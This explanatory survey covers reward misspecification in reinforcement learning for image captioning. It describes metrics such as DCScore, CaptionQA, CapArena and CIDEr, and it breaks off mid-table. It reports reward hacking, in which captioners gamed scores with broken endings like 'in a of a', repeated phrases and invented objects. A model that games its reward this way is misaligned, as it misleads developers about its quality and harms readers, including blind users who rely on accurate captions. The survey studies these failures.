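# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning for image captioning: trade-offs between correctness, coverage, usefulness and fluency

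## What is a captioning reward, and when does it reward the wrong thing?

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words. Most current captioning programs are vision-language models, neural networks that take in an image and a written instruction and produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. According to *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), earlier systems wrote short sentences around a fixed list of objects, while these models can fill a paragraph or more with colours, positions, lettering and background.

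Developers increasingly train captioning models by reinforcement learning. The captioner (the model being trained, also called the policy) writes captions, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. Nobody has a formula for a good caption, so every reward measures only some of the qualities that make a caption good, and the captioner can often improve those at the expense of the others.

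### Who reads captions

Blind and low-vision people are the most obvious readers of image captions. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 of them in the United States who regularly used AI captioning tools. Of these, 77% used the tools at least weekly to identify products such as packaged food and toiletries. The most common error they reported was missing information, such as a brand name or the ingredients.

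Search systems also use captions. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), engineers used an in-house model to generate captions for Facebook and Instagram videos. Retrieval improved a good deal over user-written captions, but the accuracy of video classification fell. The engineers suspected that repetitive phrasing caused the drop.

The largest use of captions is probably training other models. Vision-language models learn from captions to connect images with language, but the text that accompanies pictures on the web is poorly suited to this. *MONET* (2026), which documents a large image dataset, gives examples of original web captions that miss the content of the image entirely. Companies that build image generators therefore use vision-language models to rewrite captions in bulk. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes this practice as standard in the industry. In *CapRL*,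 Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one small captioner, trained by reinforcement learning, to describe five million images. Any flaw that the reward had introduced into that captioner would have passed into the next model's training data.

### Training by imitation and training by reward

The older way to train a captioner is supervised. A dataset pairs each image $x$ with a reference caption $y$, written by a person or a stronger model, and training raises the probability that the captioner assigns to each token of the reference, given the image and the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise is

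$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

A model trained to imitate reference captions inherits their faults. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CCCaption* that human annotators write down what they happen to notice and care about, so references are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Xing and colleagues add that a picture has many accurate descriptions, and that a model trained to match one of them tends to memorise its wording. Good references are also expensive.

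Reinforcement learning drops the demand for a match. The captioner writes its own caption $\hat{y}$, a reward function $R$ scores it, and training maximises the average score:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,\hat{y})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward over images and the captions the model writes for them. $R$ can be anything that returns a number, such as a fixed rule, a check on answers, or a judge (a language or vision-language model that grades the caption). $R$ may still compare the caption with a reference caption, but the captioner no longer has to reproduce the reference.

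The optional second term penalises drift from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the captioner's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the penalty. Designers pick a reward because it tracks what they want over the behaviour of some ordinary model. Hard optimisation can lead the model to behave in ways for which the reward no longer tracks what they want, and staying close to the starting model limits the damage. The paper proves that maximising the reward minus a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true quality.

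Captioning researchers disagree on whether they need the penalty. Xing and colleagues kept it to keep training stable, and the objective in *VCap* (2026) also includes one. The main runs of *SafeCap* (2026), a project that trains captions to make models safer, did not use one, and the objective that Ye and colleagues give does not include one.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Recent captioning work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO. The earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, needed a second network, about the same size as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO removes that network and instead compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same input. One training step for a captioner runs as follows.

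1. The captioner writes several captions for the same image. Each of them is a rollout.
2. The reward function scores every rollout, which gives $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This yields the advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$.
5. It updates the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule bounds the effect of a single update, and the KL penalty, where there is one, pulls the captioner back towards its starting point.

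If four captions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 would give the same advantages, because GRPO uses only each score's distance from the group mean relative to the spread. So when the captions in a group are nearly equal in quality, a small quirk in the judge's scoring can decide the direction of the update.

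The basic version of the algorithm also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a long caption scores well overall but its sixth sentence mentions a lamp that isn't in the image, the update makes that mention more likely along with the rest of the caption.

### Correctness, coverage, utility and linguistic quality

To score a caption's content, researchers usually split it into claims (called "atomic assertions" in some papers), the smallest statements that can be true or false of the image. How to split a caption is partly a matter of convention. For example, *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps "black-and-white dog" as one claim, because "black dog" and "white dog" would contradict each other.

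Suppose a photograph of a kitchen contains ten facts worth stating, and a captioner writes three captions for it. Caption A is the sentence "A grey cat is asleep on a chair." Its four claims (there is a cat, it is grey, it is asleep, it is on a chair) are all true. Caption B is a paragraph with some mistakes. Caption C is a page-long inventory.

| Caption | Claims | True claims | Facts covered | Correctness | Coverage |
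|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| C | 30 | 18 | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Correctness, or precision, is the share of a caption's claims that are true of the image. A claim that the image does not support is a hallucination; B has three and C has twelve. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the facts worth stating that the caption states. B makes nine true claims but covers only eight facts, and C makes eighteen and covers ten. The extra claims are repetitions or true details that were not listed as worth stating, such as a socket on the wall. Tang and colleagues compare the caption with the complete set of facts in the image, so this surplus cannot arise under their definitions, but they acknowledge that no one can observe that set. In practice, a reference caption or a list of questions must be used instead, and the person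 who writes it decides which facts count.

Suppose A, B and C are the rollouts of one GRPO step. With correctness as the only reward, their advantages are +1.31, −0.20 and −1.11, so the update favours A, and over many steps the captioner learns to make a few safe claims and stop. With coverage as the only reward, the advantages are −1.34, +0.27 and +1.07, so the update favours C even though it contains twelve false claims. Many readers would choose B, but it has only a small advantage, positive or negative, under either reward. The natural response is to use both rewards, though the result depends on how they are added.

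Utility is how well a reader who sees only the caption can answer questions about the image. Xing and colleagues made this a reward by giving the caption to a language model that cannot see the image and measuring the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly. If one question is what stands on the kitchen stove, a reader of C can find the answer in the caption, while a reader of A has to guess. Utility behaves much like coverage of the facts the question writer had in mind. C's false claims do not lower its reward unless a question is about them.

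None of these numbers depends much on how readable the text is. Splitting B into twelve fragments, shuffling them and dropping the verbs that add no information would leave its correctness at 0.75 and its coverage at 0.8, but would lower its linguistic quality. Ye and colleagues measure linguistic quality by having a language model grade the text on clarity (whether it is readable and unambiguous), fluency (whether it is grammatical and natural) and coherency (whether its parts fit together), then averaging the three grades. This score doesn't measure truth, so a well-written paragraph about a different kitchen could get full marks.

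### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification by comparing a true objective with a proxy. The true objective, $r^*$, is what the developers want, which nobody can write down in full. The proxy, $\tilde{r}$, is the reward that training uses. The reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde{r}$ fails to preserve the order of preference given by $r^*$. For example, if the developers prefer caption B to caption C but the reward ranks C higher, the reward is misspecified even before any training has taken place.

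Some reward misspecification is unavoidable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, point out that real tasks have many desiderata, often in conflict, and that designers fall back on what they can measure. They describe three kinds of misspecification, all of which can occur in captioning. A misweighted reward includes the right qualities in the wrong proportions, such as coverage at three times the weight readers would give it. An ontological misspecification replaces the desired quality with a different one, as when caption length stands in for detail. A misspecification of scope measures the right quality over too small a domain, as when questions cover only the foreground. *SafeCap* has a related limitation. The language model behind its reward receives the caption but not the image, so the reward cannot by itself identify factual errors, as the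 project's discussion of limitations acknowledges.

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without improving the captions, or while making them worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so an incomplete reward can be harmless, though it rarely is. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random, as a captioner does when it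 samples words), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant.

The theorem shows that a route to worse behaviour exists, but not that training will take it, and the paper itself calls its definition conservative. Pan and colleagues studied this experimentally, training agents on nine misspecified rewards in four simulated settings, from traffic control to blood glucose. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. In most cases the two rewards were strongly correlated to begin with. This matters for captioning because the usual argument for a judge is that its scores agree with human ratings, and agreement on existing captions doesn't guarantee agreement on the captions that training will produce.

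Reward hacking does not require the captioner to plan anything. If a judge slightly favours long captions, the longer rollouts in each group will tend to get positive advantages, and the captioner will drift towards longer captions. A bias towards short captions has the opposite effect. Xing and colleagues report that judge models have both kinds of bias, and the later *CapRL++* (2026) repeats the warning for video.

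### Bad rewards and weak vision

Some captioning errors come from poor perception of the image rather than from the reward. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of the products in photographs without quality problems, but 75% in those that were blurred, badly framed or rotated. Errors that become more common as photograph quality falls are failures of perception.

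Faults that look like reward hacking can be present before a model is trained on the reward. Hu and colleagues examined six existing captioners on 198 images before doing any reinforcement learning of their own. On average, contradictions of the reference caption were about 10 percentage points more common in the middle half of a caption than in its opening quarter. Sentences that matched nothing in the reference rose from 10% of the opening quarter to 28% of the last. Some of these may be correct details that the reference lacks, while others are filler about a calm and pleasant atmosphere. Someone who found the same pattern after training on a new reward, without having checked the starting model, might easily blame the reward.

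*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each trained model's outputs with those of its supervised baseline and selects the cases where the reward rose. A much larger judge model then classifies which of these cases are hacking. In several settings, hacking was more common among these cases than among all outputs, so the reward gains fell disproportionately on bad answers. The tasks were safety questions and charts, so the rates cannot be applied to captions, but the same method can be used for them.

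Tang and colleagues plotted reward and correctness over a captioning training run. Late in the run, correctness fell markedly while the reward kept rising. Weak vision would have kept correctness low from the start, so a late decline while the reward rises is much better evidence that the reward is at fault.

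## How are correctness, coverage, usefulness and fluency measured?

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. Most of the evidence on captioning rewards comes from a few such measures, mainly DCScore (correctness and coverage), CaptionQA (usefulness) and CapArena (preference between whole captions). Like the rewards, each measure covers only some of what readers want from a caption, so a model that improves on one may have got worse on another.

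### Why word overlap fails on long captions

The oldest automatic scores compare a caption's words with those of one or more reference captions. BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation, counts shared n-grams (runs of consecutive words). METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. CIDEr, which later became a popular training reward, measures how closely a caption agrees with several references.

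Suppose the reference is "A grey cat is asleep on a wooden chair." The caption "A grey cat is asleep on a wooden table" shares eight of the reference's nine words and seven of its eight pairs of neighbouring words, but puts the cat in the wrong place. "On the wooden seat, an ash-coloured cat naps" is true, but shares only three words with the reference and no pairs. In a paragraph there are many more ways to choose, order and phrase the details, so word overlap is an even poorer guide to truth. Short references add to the problem. Captions in MSCOCO, a widely used dataset of everyday photographs, average ten words (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025, *CapArena*), so most of a modern caption has nothing in the reference to match.

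*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with annotators' ratings of 500 captions from various models. The correlation with the ratings was 0.05 for CIDEr, 0.34 for BLEU and 0.36 for METEOR, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

CLIPScore does not use reference captions. A model called CLIP turns the image and the caption into vectors, and the score is the similarity between them. When Cheng and colleagues ranked captioning models by CLIPScore, the ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the human ranking, so the models that people preferred tended to score lower. They conclude that models like CLIP cannot match the fine details of a long description to the image.

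### Correctness: invented objects and false claims

CHAIR, which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced, was an early attempt to measure hallucination directly. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions and looks them up in MSCOCO's object labels and reference sentences. It then computes two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

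Lower is better. (The 2018 paper counted sentences in the second rate; recent work counts whole captions.)

CHAIR depends on a fixed list of object categories, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains. A wrong colour, a misread label or an invented object outside the list leaves the score unchanged. CHAIR also does not penalise omissions, so a captioner can improve its score by mentioning fewer things. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports object recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions.

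The per-caption rate also rises with length. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 23% of captions with five objects will contain an error, and 64% of captions with twenty will. But CHAIR is still used for long captions, such as the descriptions of up to 512 tokens in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

Claim-level measures use a language model to split the caption into claims and a judge to check each one, so they don't need a list of objects. FaithScore checks claims against the image alone, and FActScore checks them against a reference text alone. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) uses both sources, with GPT-4o as the judge, and reports closer agreement with human evaluation of factuality than FaithScore or FActScore. The sources complement each other because a judge may misperceive the image, but without the image it can't tell an invented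 detail from a true one that the reference omits.

A factuality score does not measure what a caption leaves out. In the ratings that Ye, Zeng and colleagues collected, FaithScore had a correlation of only 0.19 with human judgement. This is weak evidence that FaithScore measures truth poorly, because the annotators rated captions as a whole and probably gave credit for completeness. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* measures coverage with a separate metric, so readers can see both factuality and coverage.

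### Correctness and coverage in one score

DCScore, which *Painting with Words* introduced, merges them. It works in three steps.

1. A language model splits the caption into $n$ claims. Human experts have already split the reference caption into $m$ claims.
2. A language model finds the claims that the reference also contains or implies. There are $q$ of them.
3. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers yes or no to whether each claim in the caption is correct. Of the $t$ correct claims, $e$ are extra, meaning that the reference lacks them.

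Precision and recall are then

$$s_p = \frac{t}{n}, \qquad s_r = \frac{q + e}{m + e}.$$

DCScore adds the extra claims to both the numerator and denominator of recall, as if the reference had included them. The F1 score, $2 s_p s_r/(s_p + s_r)$, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two.

The final score, $\mathcal{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_f + s_f')$, is the average of two F1 scores. The first, $s_f$, covers every claim in the caption, while the second, $s_f'$, covers only claims that directly describe the image. Papers usually multiply the final score by 100.

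The results below are for the three kitchen captions from the previous section. We assume that all claims are descriptive and that the surplus true claims are details missing from the reference.

| Caption | Precision | Share of reference facts covered | DCScore recall | DCScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one safe sentence) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 57 |
| B (paragraph with some errors) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 78 |
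| C (page-long inventory) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 75 |

B scores highest, but C comes close despite its twelve false claims. Crediting details that the reference lacks avoids penalizing a caption when the reference is incomplete, but it also rewards padding. Adding twenty true but trivial claims about sockets and door handles to B would raise its precision to 0.91, its recall to 0.94 and its DCScore to 92, although it would still cover only eight of the ten facts worth stating.

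DeCapBench, the benchmark built on DCScore, uses 400 images with long, human-curated descriptions from the ImageInWords dataset. DCScore's correlation with the human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best metric. Replacing the long references with short ones in the style of MSCOCO lowered the correlation to 0.55, so part of DCScore's advantage comes from its long references. DeCapBench's ranking of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their ranking by public votes on image descriptions.

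Any merged score also determines how heavily an error counts relative to an omission. *CAPEval*, a benchmark that evaluates captions separately for image understanding and image generation, gives the example of an image with ten facts. One caption mentions nine of them but gets two wrong, while another mentions five and gets them all right. The first has the higher F1 score, 0.74 to 0.67, but a blind shopper who cannot spot the two errors might well prefer the second.

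### Usefulness: answering questions from the caption

A caption can also be judged by what a reader can do with it. To separate how well a model perceives from how well it reasons, *Prism* (2024) has a vision-language model describe the image in text and a language model answer a question about the image from that text alone. The instruction to the describing model can be generic, or the answering model can write it based on the question. Only the generic version tests ordinary captioning, because a captioner normally has no access to its readers' questions.

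*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a caption benchmark based on the same idea. It has 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image, in four domains: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the captions and answers the questions.

The two tests describe the reader's task differently. Prism's reader generates an answer from the description. CaptionQA's reader may decline, because every question except the yes/no ones includes the option "Cannot answer from the caption." The score for a question with $K$ ordinary options is

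$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the correct answer,} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong answer,} \\ \tfrac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{for declining.} \end{cases}$$

With four options, declining to answer earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that blind guessing would earn on average. An omission therefore scores higher than an error. A caption that omits the colour of a car earns 0.30 on a question about it, while one that gives the wrong colour will probably earn nothing. A caption so empty that the reader declined every four-option question would still score 30 out of 100 on them.

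Three OpenAI models wrote the questions from lists of useful information that human experts had edited. To remove questions that can be answered from general knowledge, Yang and colleagues asked a language model each question ten times without the image and discarded those it answered noticeably better than chance. Checks by vision-language models and people then raised the share of valid questions from 86–88% to 95–100%, depending on the domain.

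Models that answered questions about images almost equally well differed by up to 32% in how useful their captions were. Strong proprietary models lost 9 to 16% when the answers had to come from their captions instead of the image.

Yang and colleagues criticise tests of thoroughness for encouraging exhaustive, noisy captions, but CaptionQA's own formula does not account for length. With 50 questions per image, a longer caption has more chances to supply an answer. As with the question-answering reward in *CapRL*, a false claim lowers the score only if a question touches on it. The score is also a poor guide to whether a person would want to read the caption, because the language model that reads it can extract a fact from a clumsy list about as easily as from good prose.

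### Preference between whole captions

Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to grade single captions from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content of the image, and the annotators could not grade them consistently. Asking annotators to choose the better of two captions worked well enough to build a ranking, CapArena.

Cheng and colleagues had more than ten graduate students in natural language processing, including four of the paper's authors, compare captions by 14 models and by human writers. The photographs came from DOCCI, a dataset with long human descriptions. By February 2025 the students had cast 6,522 votes, taking an average of 142 seconds on each. On 400 pairs judged by different annotators, they agreed 78% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to different views of what matters in an image. The guidelines told annotators to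 imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person, but none of the annotators had a visual impairment.

The "CapArena" scores in training papers usually come from the automated version, CapArena-Auto. GPT-4o uses the image and a human reference to compare two captions, one from the model under test and one from a fixed opponent (GPT-4o itself, CogVLM-19B or MiniCPM-8B). A win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The data file in the *CapArena* repository lists one opponent for each of the 600 images, and published scores are in steps of half a point. Both facts are consistent with 200 comparisons per opponent and a scale from −100 to +100. On that scale, a score of −34 with no draws would mean winning 33% of comparisons and losing 67%. The oldest model on the leaderboard, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores −94.

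A rule that always picks the longer caption agreed with the human votes 58.5% of the time, counting ties as a third possible outcome, compared with 57.6% for METEOR and 62.8% for GPT-4o as a judge. Human annotators agreed with one another 68.3% of the time. The length rule's result doesn't prove that people favour length for its own sake, because longer captions often contain more information, and the annotators had instructions to penalise wordy or repetitive captions. GPT-4o's prompt repeats most of the annotators' guidelines but omits the one about length, so it contains no instruction to penalise padding.

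The leaderboard only partly follows caption length. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote captions about two and a half times as long and scored 31. Ranking models by caption length alone correlated at 0.71 with the human ranking, while GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.93 without a reference and 0.94 with one.

These high correlations are for rankings of models, where errors on single pairs of captions largely cancel out. Choosing between two captions is much harder. When the captions came from models of similar strength, GPT-4o with a reference matched the human vote 56% of the time, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time. GRPO relies on these harder comparisons because it compares captions that the same captioner wrote for the same image, so a judge that ranks models almost perfectly may still give noisy training signals.

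### Fluency and a combined score

None of the tests above scores writing quality separately. CapArena's judge may consider it, but its guidelines focus on precision and informativeness. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues) argues that CaptionQA and DCScore do not adequately capture linguistic quality. Its own grader gives marks from 1 to 10 for clarity, fluency and coherency, and is instructed to penalise overloaded sentences, needless repetition, stacked adjectives and text that reads like a list of facts.

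They combine this grade with precision and coverage in b-CapScore, which uses DCScore's images and human references and takes the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{b-CapScore} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{R_{prec}} + \frac{1}{R_{rec}} + \frac{1}{R_{ling}}}.$$

One low component lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. With a precision of 0.75, a coverage of 0.8 and a linguistic grade of 0.9, the score is 0.81. If the linguistic grade falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.51, while an ordinary average would drop only to 0.62.

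Precision is also stricter than in DCScore. A claim counts only if it is true and a person could point to it, or to evidence for it, in the image. "The road is wet" passes if there are puddles, but "creates a welcoming atmosphere" fails. Coverage is the share of reference facts that the caption states, so B's sockets and door handles would no longer raise coverage, although they would still raise precision.

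To validate b-CapScore, Ye, Saveris and colleagues ranked the CapArena models by their average score. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.956, against 0.943 for both DCScore and GPT-4o as a judge with references. This advantage is small, since with 14 models, three fewer swaps between neighbours in the ranking would produce it. The comparison validates only the combined score and does not show how well the linguistic grade matches human opinion. Because the team trains its captioner on nearly the same three quantities, b-CapScore is not an independent test of that captioner.

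### What each test rewards and misses

| Test | What improves the result | What the result misses |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr | Wording close to the reference | Errors in familiar wording; true details in different words |
| CHAIR | Few mentions of objects absent from the labels and references | Wrong colours, positions and lettering; objects outside the list; omissions, unless recall is reported too |
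| Claim-level factuality | A high share of true claims | Omissions; the importance of each claim; prose quality |
| DCScore | True claims, including ones the reference lacks | Whether details matter; padding with true trivia; prose quality |
| Prism, CaptionQA | Text from which a language model can answer the questions | False claims that no question touches; excess length; prose quality |
| CapArena-Auto | GPT-4o's preference over three fixed opponents | Which quality decided the comparison; usefulness for a particular task |
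| b-CapScore | Balance between true visible claims, coverage of the reference and graded prose | Needs that the reference does not reflect; errors by the judge |

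## What went wrong when captioners were rewarded for matching reference sentences or image embeddings?

Between 2016 and 2024, captioning researchers also used most of the older scores in the table above as training rewards, and nearly every one produced a recognisable fault. The faults are easy to see because the captioners were much smaller than today's and typically wrote a single sentence of about ten words for an MSCOCO photograph.

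### Self-critical sequence training

Supervised training suffers from exposure bias. During training, the captioner predicts each word from the preceding words of a human reference. In use, it continues its own words, so an early mistake leaves it continuing text unlike what it saw in training. Researchers also wanted to raise the scores they used to compare captioners. Ordinary gradient methods cannot do this because counts of matching words do not change smoothly with the model's weights, but reinforcement learning can because it needs only the score.

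The obstacle was noise. A basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE makes each sampled caption more probable in proportion to its reward, and the resulting updates vary wildly from sample to sample. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this variance without changing the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled words. Earlier systems trained an extra component to estimate the baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the reward of the captioner's own greedy caption, which it writes by always choosing the most probable next word. With $w^s$ for the sampled caption and $\hat{w}$ for the greedy one, the gradient of the loss is

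$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

If the greedy caption scores 1.0, a sample that scores 1.2 becomes more probable, and one that scores 0.7 becomes less probable.

Rennie and colleagues first trained their captioners by imitation and then switched to CIDEr as the reward. On the official MSCOCO test server, a group of four such captioners working together raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. They also trained one simple captioner on each of the standard scores in turn:

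| Reward | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 28.6 | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 |

Each of the four rewards produced the best result on its own score. Training on METEOR pushed the other three scores below their starting values, while training on CIDEr raised all four, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on CIDEr. But all four scores compare words with the same references, so they can all rise while the captions get worse in a way none of them measures.

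Captioning researchers kept using self-critical sequence training. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline with one that worked better and needed no extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used CIDEr as the reward, with the average reward of the captions sampled for an image as the baseline. GRPO starts from the same kind of average, so the algorithm has changed less than the rewards have.

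### Broken endings

The score that *CIDEr* (2014) introduced compares runs of one to four words. It gives a run more weight the more often it occurs in the references for the image, and less weight the more common it is across the whole dataset. "Fire hydrant" therefore counts for a lot and "on a" for very little. For each length $n$, the weights form a vector $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption $c$ and its $m$ references $s_j$:

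$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

The final score combines the scores for the four n-gram lengths. Rennie and colleagues trained on a variant called CIDEr-D. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) explains that this variant was meant to resist gaming by limiting the credit for repeating a phrase and penalising captions whose length differs from that of the references.

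Captioners rewarded for matching reference sentences learned to exploit the reward with ungrammatical captions. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained two captioners with the self-critical method and found that 46.4% and 43.7% of their captions ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". Neither captioner had produced any before reinforcement learning. Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, give the example "a little girl holding a cat in a of a", which scored 1.48, while a human caption for the same picture scored 1.39.

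Li and colleagues trace the fragments to the design of CIDEr. Suppose the captioner has mentioned the girl and the cat and can't confidently add anything else. If it stops, CIDEr may penalize the caption for being short. If it adds another object and gets it wrong, it introduces a rare, heavily weighted word that matches nothing in the references. Adding "in a" avoids both problems because it lengthens the caption, has a fair chance of appearing in a reference, and carries so little weight that a mismatch barely lowers the score.

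When Guo and colleagues cut the fragments off, one captioner's CIDEr score fell from 101.8 to 96.1 and the other's from 105.7 to 100.8. With imitation training alone, the captioners had scored 89.8 and 95.1, so nearly half of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the fragments.

The remedy was to allow a word during training only if it completed a sequence of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the training captions. This cut the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the broken endings. With four-word sequences, the better captioner scored 102.0, slightly above its unrestricted counterpart's score after broken endings were trimmed. In 1,000 comparisons on 200 images, people preferred the restricted captioner 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, with 349 ties. But the unrestricted captioner still had the higher CIDEr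 score on the MSCOCO test server, 109.3 to 104.7, even though 72.7% of its captions had broken endings.

Rennie and colleagues had noticed the same fragments and used a simpler fix, counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word when they computed the reward. Human captions almost never stop after "with a", so a fragment ending that way, with the marker included, rarely matches the end of a reference caption.

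### Repetition

*SPICE* (2016) is a metric meant to compare meaning instead of wording. A parser turns the caption and the references into lists of objects, attributes and relations. "A grey cat is asleep on a chair" would yield a cat, a chair, the cat being grey, the cat being asleep, and the cat being on the chair. The score is the F1 for matches between the caption's items and the references' items.

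SPICE treats the items as a set, so mentioning the cat on the chair a second time doesn't change the score. Grammar matters only when errors keep the parser from reading the sentence correctly. A captioner trained on SPICE can therefore repeat itself without lowering its score while it tries further combinations, some of which may match the references.

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) reports that a SPICE-trained captioner described a photograph of a fire engine with a long string that included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". The paper distinguishes two conditions that apply to any reward. Captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be ones that people consider good. SPICE met the first condition but failed the second. Checking a score against human ratings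 of existing captions mostly tests the first.

Their solution was SPIDEr, an equal mixture of SPICE for content and CIDEr for fluent wording. They compared it with a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE by having three raters grade each caption for 492 images. Raters judged 38% of the captions from imitation training to be at least "okay". SPIDEr beat the other mixture by 4 percentage points, although the other mixture scored higher on every standard automatic measure. Both were far below human captions, 87% of which were rated at least "okay" on a separate set of images.

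SPIDEr reduced repetition but did not fix the broken endings. Li and colleagues also trained on CIDEr plus SPICE, and one of the resulting captions was "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found CIDEr and SPIDEr the best rewards overall, but SPIDEr is harder to use because SPICE is very slow to compute and has to be computed for every sampled caption.

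### Invented objects

An invented object is harder to spot than a broken ending, because the caption reads well and only the image shows that it is false. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* compared five captioners before and after training on CIDEr, using the per-caption CHAIR rate.

| Captioner | CIDEr, imitation → CIDEr reward | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
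| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

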